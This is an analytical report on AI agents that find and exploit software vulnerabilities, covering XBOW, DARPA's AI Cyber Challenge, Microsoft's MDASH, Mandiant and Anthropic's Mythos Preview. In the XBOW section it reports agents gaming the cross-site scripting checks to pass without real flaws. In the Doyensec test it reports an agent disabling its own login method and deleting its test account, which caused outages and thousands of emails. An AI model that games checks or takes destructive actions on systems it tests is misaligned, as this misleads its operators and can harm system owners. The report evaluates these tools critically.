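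Agents also cheated on XBOW's checks. Dolan-Gavitt showed three cases in which an agent exploited a gap in the check for cross-site scripting and passed without finding a real flaw. Stricter checks close such gaps but reject more real flaws. Although Dolan-Gavitt promised "zero false positives" in his talk, de Moor told CyberScoop that the false positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

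### How autonomous it was

XBOW wrote that its agent "requires no human input", which is roughly accurate for a single target. De Moor said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that someone gives the agent a web address and perhaps login details, and it then works alone until it reports its exploits.

People were involved at several other points. Staff helped language models interpret each programme's rules, but one programme that banned automatic scanners still removed XBOW. Engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

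The last of these matters most for the results. The rates of 41% and 72% describe the agent and its reviewers together, and XBOW's post doesn't give the number of findings the reviewers held back. If they held back many, the agent alone would have done worse. The agent can fairly be called "fully autonomous" in how it found the flaws, but it reached the top of the ranking with the reviewers' help.

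### Common flaws and small bounties

Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He put XBOW's score at around 17, apparently on the measure that HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* calls Impact, which is the average reputation earned per bounty on a scale from 0 to 50. Under the rules above, a bounty a little below a programme's average earns 15 points and one above it earns 25, so 17 suggests mostly average or smaller bounties. The score may slightly understate the size of XBOW's bounties, because the first ten bounties that any programme pays count as small.

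Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, called XBOW's findings "surface material", the sort that automation already finds. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all easy to test for and confirm. This fits XBOW's method, because the agent can only report what its software can check. In the open-source tests, one common kind of cross-site scripting made up 46% of the reported vulnerabilities.

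De Moor rejected this description and promised examples of more complex flaws. XBOW had already cited a previously unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product for connecting to company networks, and said the flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. One such finding is enough to show that the agent can find nontrivial flaws, but Prins's score is better evidence of what its typical findings were like.

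Another complaint was that a company with investors and engineers was competing against individuals. HackerOne responded by ranking companies separately. De Moor said that bounties had so far brought in less than the agent cost to run, though many payments were still pending. Bounty income is an incomplete measure of the work's value, because disclosure programmes pay nothing even for a serious flaw.

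In August 2025 XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking. Nico Waisman, its head of security, wrote that the company had answered its question about whether an agent could match a human hacker and now wanted to test customers' software before release. He added that XBOW "isn't here to replace pentesters" and would keep testing experimental features on HackerOne. The losses may also have contributed to the decision.

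A later result suggests that a high position on the company ranking isn't very hard to reach. In July 2026, FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) announced that the firm's agent had placed third among companies in the US. Of the 150 reports in its main three-month period, programmes had accepted 19, and another 58 were duplicates. The valid rate was therefore 13%, or 51% if duplicates are included. The budget for the three months works out to about $790 per accepted report. These figures also come from the seller, but a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to invent such weak ones.

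### A test by outsiders

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the security consultancy Doyensec, which compared XBOW with a rival product, Aikido, in spring 2026. Aikido paid for the study and had input on some of its constraints, but Carettoni and Trummer write in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* that it took no part in collecting or presenting the results. They picked two applications at random from a list of 442, bought a $4,000 test of each application from each company, and checked every finding by hand.

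On Fider, a program for collecting user feedback, XBOW made 25 findings, of which 24 were real, and Aikido made 19, of which 17 were real. These counts come from *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido* by Pedhapati, who runs technology at another competitor. ThreatCluster's *Aikido Outperforms XBOW in AI Penetration Testing Benchmark* gives totals of 49 real findings for Aikido and 31 for XBOW across Fider and a second application, a photo gallery. Aikido must therefore have made 32 real findings on the photo gallery, and XBOW only 7. Each product made more real findings on one of the two applications, so these results can't show which is better in general.

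XBOW's false-positive rate was 3%, which implies that 31 of its 32 findings were real, a valid rate of 97% (95% confidence interval 84% to 99%). This rate is much higher than those on HackerOne, partly because Doyensec checked only whether a flaw was real, not whether it was new or the owner wanted to know about it. XBOW also had the source code this time. Its tests cost about $260 per real finding.

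Doyensec deliberately didn't measure recall, so nobody knows how many flaws both products missed. XBOW could use only one account at a time, so it couldn't log in as two users and compare what each was allowed to see. Carettoni and Trummer thought it might have missed some flaws as a result.

The test of Fider also needed a lot of help. XBOW's agent switched off the login method it depended on and, after a restart, deleted its own test account. Doyensec had to block the functions the agent had used. The server stopped responding twice, and the test left more than 4,000 database entries and made the application send over 4,800 emails. XBOW delivered the report 11 days after the test began. The photo gallery test ran without interruption. Doyensec had set up both applications for testing, so nobody lost anything, but the same behaviour on a live shop would have locked out customers.

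### Cobalt's survey and what buyers want

In June 2026 the testing company Cobalt published a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that the share who favoured relying entirely on AI automation for security testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9%. Another 47% preferred a mix of automation and people, up 22 points. Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026) reports that the remaining 44% supported automation for lower-risk systems. Every reported answer therefore included some automated testing.

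Each survey had about 450 respondents, so sampling error alone can't explain a fall of 20 points. But a fall in people's preferences doesn't show that the agents got worse. Cobalt explains the fall by noting that 78% of respondents had known automated tools to miss critical vulnerabilities. That figure covers automated scanning tools generally, not just AI agents, and there is no matching figure for human testers, though human testers also missed flaws at Stanford.

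The survey found growing demand for a mixture of AI and human testing. Cobalt has an obvious interest in that result, because it sells tests led by about 500 human testers and was about to sell such a mixture. Less than a month after the survey, it launched "Autonomous Pentest". Help Net Security's *Cobalt adds Autonomous Pentest to scale application security testing* (2026) explains that Cobalt's professionals direct each test. On 1 December, Cobalt added continuous AI scanning between scheduled tests, with people validating the findings, according to Help Net Security's *Cobalt pairs AI scanning with expert validation between scheduled pentests* (2026).

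Its competitors made the same choice, however. HackerOne began selling agent-run tests with human validation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne brings Agentic PTaaS to continuous, expert-validated pentesting* (2026). Bugcrowd's agents test web applications continuously and check their own findings, but the company leaves complex business-logic flaws to people, according to Help Net Security's *Bugcrowd introduces Savant Pathseeker for agentic penetration testing with exploit validation* (2026). All three companies have large communities of human testers to keep in work. XBOW has no such community and still markets its product as autonomous. In May 2026, it announced that it had Fortune 500 customers and had recently raised another round of funding.

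A company may need a person's name on a test report to comply with a security standard, however good its agent is. Bright Defense, which also sells mixed testing, points out that the standard for companies handling payment cards requires a qualified and organisationally independent tester.

IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* reports on a later Cobalt survey of penetration testers, with data from September 2026. It says 98% used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. Testers have an interest in protecting their jobs, and Cobalt sells their services. AISI's results on Zero Energy show that the best agents can now carry out attacks of this kind. But testers who have permission to attack a client's live systems also have to worry about what the agent might break, and the deleted account on Fider is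 a mild example.

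## Finding and fixing bugs where the answers are known: DARPA's contest and Microsoft's scanner

XBOW's results on HackerOne show roughly how many of its reports were valid, but not how many flaws it missed. Calculating recall, the share of flaws found, requires a full list of the flaws, and the simplest way to get one is to plant them. Recall on planted flaws applies to naturally occurring ones only if both are about equally hard to find.

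The largest test with planted flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Several members of the winning team then moved to Microsoft and built a scanner that the company now uses on Windows.

### The rules of the final

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, directed the study, and several organisers co-wrote it, so it is well informed but not independent.

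The final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C or Java. Most were new flaws based on old ones, so a language model couldn't simply reproduce a memorised answer. Some challenges required a system to search an entire program, while others only required it to examine a recent change to the code. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

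*PatchIsland* (2026), which describes part of the winning system, reports that the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. The organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest.

A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw (the organisers called such an input a proof). It earned up to 6 for a patch, up to 1 for judging whether a given bug report was valid, and up to 7 for correctly grouping its findings about the same flaw. Late submissions earned as little as half the points.

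The penalty for inaccuracy was mild. If half of a system's submissions on a challenge were wrong, it lost about 6% of its points for that challenge. The company Theori came third although only about 20 of its 63 patches were right. In a real project, the maintainers would have had to read and reject the rest.

### What the systems found and what it cost

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70, so its slides and podcast still have the lower rates of 77% and 61%. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). The challenges and some rules changed between rounds, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

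The 86% combines the results of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted correct proofs of 43 different flaws. Its own recall was at most 68%, which assumes that all 43 were planted.

Some systems missed flaws because their software broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori, which came second and third, almost stopped scoring partway through. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was a challenge based on the network tool Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project, which contained 7 of the 63 flaws. The teams had already had three unscored practice rounds, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on Team Atlanta's system. An engineer could probably have fixed some of these faults quickly, but the rules required each system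 to run without human help for six days.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Nobody knows how many other real flaws the same projects contain, so we can't calculate what share of them the systems found.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the award ceremony, defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a correct grouping, so one flaw could count several times for each team. DARPA's comparison with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars is misleading because $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw.

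The teams spent $359,000 in total, so a cost of $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates. The $152 figure probably comes from counting duplicates, since one system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

A better estimate is each team's spending divided by the number of different flaws it proved, which comes to between $900 and $2,700 per flaw for six of the teams (the seventh proved only one). That spending also paid for the teams' patches, but it doesn't include two years of development. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim says Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model alone during the competition.

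### How much a fuzzer could have done

A fuzzer is a program that feeds software many malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzers don't need a language model, and all seven systems used them. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the fuzzers contributed by running ordinary ones on the parts of each program that contained planted flaws. Each run lasted up to six hours, and they combined the results of three runs.

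| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzing alone could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the teams' systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ordinary fuzzing could have found all but 22 of the 54 flaws the teams found, so well over half of them didn't require AI. This comparison somewhat overstates what fuzzers can do, because the researchers already knew which parts of the programs to test. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching rather than detection.

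The 22 other flaws are better evidence of what language models add. Many Java programs accept only well-formed input, such as a valid spreadsheet, and random changes usually produce a file the program rejects at once. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a script that produces a valid file containing the harmful part. However, 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the system had a recent code change to examine, which indicated roughly where to look.

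Two of the seven flaws that nobody found required an input encrypted or encoded in several steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' errors accumulated from step to step, as the compounding argument predicts. They suggest giving the model a tool to check each step.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Patches are harder to check than proofs, which either trigger the flaw or don't. A patch can stop the crash without repairing the flaw, or repair it and break something else. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code a proof of each planted flaw and asked it for patches. It produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests. Security experts then read them and judged 20 (38%) to be wrong. They rejected 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler patching agent.

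Several of these patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The project's tests didn't cover this, so an owner who relied on them would have accepted the patch.

The best systems in the contest did better. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct. All 11 patches from the team Shellphish were correct, and its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. These results all come from 2025 models, and newer ones may produce fewer incorrect patches.

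### From the contest to MDASH

Kim and other members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft after the contest. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* presented their scanner, codenamed MDASH, the system of cooperating agents that scored 88% on CyberGym. MDASH passes each suspected flaw through a series of stages, most of them meant to keep false positives from reaching developers.

MDASH first indexes the code and uses the code's past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. More than 100 specialised agents then scan it, each looking for one kind of flaw. Kim explains that a model with a long list of things to look for gets distracted and may reason its way to rejecting a real finding. A general model also runs the whole time and catches more than half of the bugs, though Kim says these are mostly the shallower ones.

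Next, other agents debate whether each finding is real. Kim's team got the idea from dealing with developers, who often respond to a bug report by saying the program is meant to behave that way. One agent argues as the developer would, and another as an exploit writer would. If they disagree, MDASH lowers its confidence in the finding and spends more effort checking it.

Debate can lead the system to drop a real flaw, as MDASH did in 10 of its 52 failures on CyberGym. A language model's opinion is also not a very strong check. In DARPA's final, the organisers sent out 13 bug reports, 8 of them valid. The two systems that relied mainly on a model's judgement and assessed most of the reports got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 they would have got right by calling every report valid.

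MDASH then merges duplicates, which are common when so many agents read the same code. It then tries to prove each remaining finding by building an input that triggers the flaw and running the program on it. For a PDF viewer, the input would be a PDF file that makes the viewer crash. The proof shows that an attacker's input can reach the faulty code, and a developer can repeat it without trusting the agents. XBOW's checks work on the same principle.

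A crash doesn't show what an attacker could do with the flaw that caused it, and some flaws never cause a crash. Kim says agents still have difficulty with leaks through side effects such as a program's timing, and with departures from a formal specification.

### What 21 out of 21 means

Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a small Windows driver that the company uses in job interviews for security researchers. StorageDrive contains 21 planted flaws, and MDASH found all of them with no false positives. Microsoft has never published the driver's code, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen it in training.

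The company also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to test whether it could find flaws that people had reported over five years. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all 7 in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic.

The samples are small, so the true recall could be a good deal lower. If an agent finds each flaw independently with probability p, it finds all 21 with probability p²¹. For p = 0.87, that is about 5%, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is 87%.

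| Test | Flaws found | Measured recall | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 100% | 87% |
| clfs.sys | 27 of 28 | 96% | 84% |
| tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% |

A scanner that misses a fifth of the flaws in tcpip.sys would still find seven out of seven about 21% of the time, and one that misses a third would do so about 6% of the time. All 21 findings on StorageDrive were real, so the valid rate there has the same bound as the recall.

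These bounds allow only for luck, and the tests may also have been easier than real work. StorageDrive's flaws, for instance, have to be findable by a job candidate. Microsoft concludes from the result that MDASH can approximate professional researchers, but showing this would require comparing MDASH with candidates on the same code.

The Windows flaws were real, but Microsoft built its specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches. If these included any of the 35 in the test, MDASH was built with some knowledge of the answers. For clfs.sys, Microsoft's engineers also wrote an extension that can build a log file to trigger a suspected flaw, and the company partly attributes the 96% to it. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many future flaws the scanner will find.

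### Sixteen new Windows flaws

On 12 May 2026, Microsoft announced 16 Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, that its engineers had found with MDASH. It had already patched at least two of them in April. An attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password.

One of the critical flaws was in a service that sets up encrypted connections. Two parts of the program were each written to manage the same piece of memory, so both released it. The code involved was spread over six files, and the best clue was another place in the program that handled the same situation correctly. Finding the flaw therefore required comparing distant parts of a large program.

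These 16 flaws show that MDASH can find serious vulnerabilities in code that experts have examined for years, but not how efficiently it does so. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft published neither MDASH's false-positive rate nor the number of candidate findings behind the 16. Sorting through 20 candidates would have been little work for the engineers, but with 2,000, most of their work would have been rejecting bad ones. Microsoft also didn't name the models it used, as The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* notes, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

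In October 2026, OpenAI published more about a similar search of Linux. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), its system produced 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them (74%), and then wrote 948 working exploits. The work cost about $1.2 million in total, or about $700 per reproduced bug. These are OpenAI's own numbers, but they are at least enough to calculate a success rate and a cost.

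OpenAI's search also suggests a way to estimate recall without planting bugs. While it was running, other contributors patched more than 100 Linux flaws of the kind it was looking for. The share of those that OpenAI's system also found would be a rough measure of its recall.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In November 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub published the results of trying MDASH on other people's software. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

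According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model trained for security made the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The projects included ImageMagick, which processes images, and Netty, which Java programs use to communicate over networks.

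"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so no more than about 5% of the raw findings became reports. The rest weren't necessarily false, since many were duplicates and others may have been too minor to report. But the agents' output needed a lot of sorting before a maintainer could use it.

The researchers averaged about two days of manual checks per project. That is about one hour of work per report if one person checked each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers did. Either way, skilled people did a large part of the job, so the cost of each finding should include their time.

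By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached released versions. The share of valid reports is at least 56%, because some of the other reports were probably still waiting for attention. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 to 60 minutes, and that reports with a checked fix made the work much faster. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time to fix flaws, rather than finding them.

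Other projects may not respond as well, because all six had received support from GitHub's fund for open-source security, and few maintainers can expect seven researchers to check their reports first. MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner* reports that US government agencies have more code in need of close review than they can currently scan, though Microsoft expects a new model to cut the cost of a scan by about half.

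### Mandiant's tool and the people who check it

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, also uses a series of agents and leaves the final check to people. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes Mandiant's tool, the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness. One agent maps the program, and a person reviews the map before the search continues. Other agents find where outside input enters, collect the relevant code and identify possible flaws. Several more agents then assess each possible flaw, with settings that make their reasoning vary more, and another combines their assessments into a verdict.

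If the verdict is that the flaw is real, a Mandiant consultant still has to reproduce the exploit and check that no other protection blocks it. The consultant discards any finding that fails. Mandiant advises others who build such tools to do the same.

The two companies look for partly different things, which may explain why Mandiant relies more on people. Many of the flaws MDASH found in Windows involve misuse of memory, which a test program can detect automatically. Mandiant's agents also look for missing permission checks, which XBOW too found hard to verify automatically.

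In one investigation into stolen company code, Mandiant says it found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Over ten months, the tool produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVEs, with about a dozen more flaws being disclosed. The ratio of CVEs to findings understates the tool's performance, because flaws in a company's private code don't normally get CVE numbers. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the findings were valid without knowing how many the consultants rejected.

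Mandiant built its own programs with planted flaws to test the tool because it worried that the models had already seen the public test sets. Tests on those programs would measure the tool's recall, the share of flaws it finds, but Help Net Security reports no results from them.

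## Anthropic's Mythos model and its thousands of reported vulnerabilities

Neither Microsoft nor Mandiant has published what share of its agents' findings were false. Anthropic publishes more about its own search for vulnerabilities, which is also much larger. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models and judged 94% of them real, but software projects had patched only 629 flaws.

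### The claims of April 2026 and the restricted release

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of work with the model by Anthropic's researchers. It reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an outsider crash the machine over a network. The paper also reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, the head of the team, as saying that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had found about 500.

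Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic kept the details secret so that attackers couldn't use them.

Anthropic also kept the model itself off the market, because the same skills would help attackers. Instead, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They were supposed to repair their systems before attackers had a model as good, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access, which any qualified security professional can apply for.

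### How the agents searched

A simple scaffold gave each agent a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input to demonstrate it.

Before the search, Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. The agents started with the highest-rated files, one file each, so that hundreds of them wouldn't report the same flaw. Afterwards, another agent read the reports and discarded those that were correct but unimportant.

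Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, so a testing tool could confirm them automatically, as with many of MDASH's findings in Windows. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of such errors from Opus 4.6, and all of the errors were real.

The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average was several hundred dollars per finding, not counting the cost of checking and fixing them.

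### From 23,019 findings to 97 patches

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It announced 23,019 findings in a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the model rated 6,202 (27%) of them as high or critical. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the number of reports and patches on the same day. These figures were still being cited in June. The November figures cover all Claude models, so they don't measure the progress of Mythos Preview alone.

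| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, so the low percentages don't mean that the other findings were false. VulnCheck, a security company that analysed Anthropic's records, notes that many candidates may be rejected on review.

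A reported flaw can also be real and stay unpatched. Anthropic gave three reasons in May. Projects normally have 90 days before the details become public, and most of that time was left. Some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to notice the patch itself. And many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so some asked Anthropic to slow down. A maintainer may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth repairing, for instance because hardly anyone can reach the affected code.

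The 90-day period accounts for much less of the delay in patching now than it did in May. It ended in August for all 1,596 early reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% of them would still have been unpatched in November. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. But most of the delay now comes from the work of fixing the vulnerabilities, or from maintainers choosing not to fix them.

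### Who checked the findings

Six security firms hired by Anthropic do most of the checking. They try to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report for the maintainer. By May, the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of these (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) of 6,376 findings of all severities.

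With samples this large, chance could shift the percentages by only a point or two. How the findings were chosen could matter more. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, so the rate for the remaining 31,590 candidates may well differ.

The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is closer to XBOW's generous valid rate of 72% than to its strict rate of 41% in what it counts. It doesn't cover the 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

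The model was better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. They suggested that, if this rate held, the remaining findings would include more than a thousand critical flaws. But the model had rated all 1,587 real flaws in the May sample high or critical, and reviewers confirmed that only 1,094 were. Exact agreement in that sample was therefore at most 69%.

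To show that it isn't inventing findings afterwards, Anthropic publishes a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the full text of the report. When it releases the text, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the report hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real, so outsiders have to wait for the text to check that. In June the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, noted that Anthropic had revealed only 27 of 1,611 entries, and asked for more data. By November the dashboard listed more than 90 public CVE records, for software including OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel.

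### Mozilla's account of Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gives stronger evidence than Anthropic because its own engineers ran much of the search and had to fix what it found. On 21 April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

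Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides those 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was therefore used to find roughly 308 of the flaws fixed that month, or 73%.

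Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the jump from 22 to 271. After the first collaboration with Anthropic, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing tools and used it with Opus 4.6 to find many flaws before it had access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla attributes the change to better models and to its own improved techniques. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had failed because those models only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The newer agents could write and run a test case to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

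People still did much of the work. More than 100 contributed code to the fixes, and others removed duplicates, judged severity, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

Mozilla's figures don't show what share of the findings were valid, because it hasn't published the number it rejected. They also don't show what share of the existing flaws were found, and Mozilla expects to find more. CVE counts don't show how many flaws were found, because Mozilla groups the ones it finds internally. Three CVE numbers cover 316 flaws in Firefox 150.

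Mozilla can also give a flaw a high rating without having a working attack. It bases the rating on the kind of crash and assumes that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to do serious harm. Some of the flaws Mozilla found would help an attacker escape the sandbox, but only once the attacker had taken over the process inside it. In Mozilla's logs, the agents repeatedly tried and failed to use one escape route that an earlier redesign had closed.

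Mozilla published 12 of the detailed reports early so that others could judge them, including reports of flaws that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. But such researchers are scarce, and Mozilla had used people and fuzzers to look for flaws for years without finding these. Mozilla worked closely with Anthropic and shares some of the publicity, but it had little reason to spend weeks fixing flaws that didn't exist.

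### About $2,000 per exploit

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested what Anthropic's models could do with flaws that were already public. A published patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers can then target machines that haven't installed it.

The researchers gave the models 21 recently patched vulnerabilities in the core of Windows, but not its source code. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of them at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The other models produced none. The researchers reran each exploit on a fresh machine, and a second agent looked for signs of cheating.

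Xiao and colleagues calculated the $2,000 cost only for Windows, though the Atlantic Council's article also applies it to Firefox. It covers the model's computing for one component of an attack. Each exploit gives someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it, so an attacker would first need such an account. They would also have to find suitable targets and avoid detection.

The Firefox part of the study is unusually good evidence about reliability because the researchers repeated each task 50 times. The agents had to write an input that triggered one of 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which ran without the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts on 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Fifty successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 94% on that task. Mythos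 Preview failed to trigger some of the other flaws in any of its first three attempts, so its reliability varied greatly between flaws.

### The case that Mythos was ordinary progress

About a week after the launch, and before Mozilla announced its 271 fixes, Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* argued that the alarm was unjustified. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had announced hundreds of zero-days found by Opus 4.6 in almost the same words it now used for Mythos Preview. Newport called the new model's higher score on the CyberGym test "solid incremental progress" and thought the model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

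Newport also drew on criticisms that Gary Marcus had collected from security researchers. One researcher, Philo Groves, objected that the model's much-publicised attack on Firefox required common protections to be turned off and used flaws that Opus had already found. Newport concluded that people should discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent verifies it. Other sceptics suspected Anthropic of advertising a model that wasn't ready to sell, ahead of a planned stock-market listing.

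Groves was right about the Firefox test, which ran without the browser's sandbox and other defences, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the test, a success rate of about 72%, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. But nearly all of the 181 relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those, the success rate fell to 4.4%. That is still higher than the 1% or less that Opus 4.6 achieved with both flaws available, but the 72% figure greatly overstates how many different flaws Mythos Preview could exploit.

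Newport's CyberGym comparison is weaker, because that test understates the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. On the harder ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced ten times as many working exploits. Its progress can fairly be called "incremental" in recognising known flaws, but not in exploiting them.

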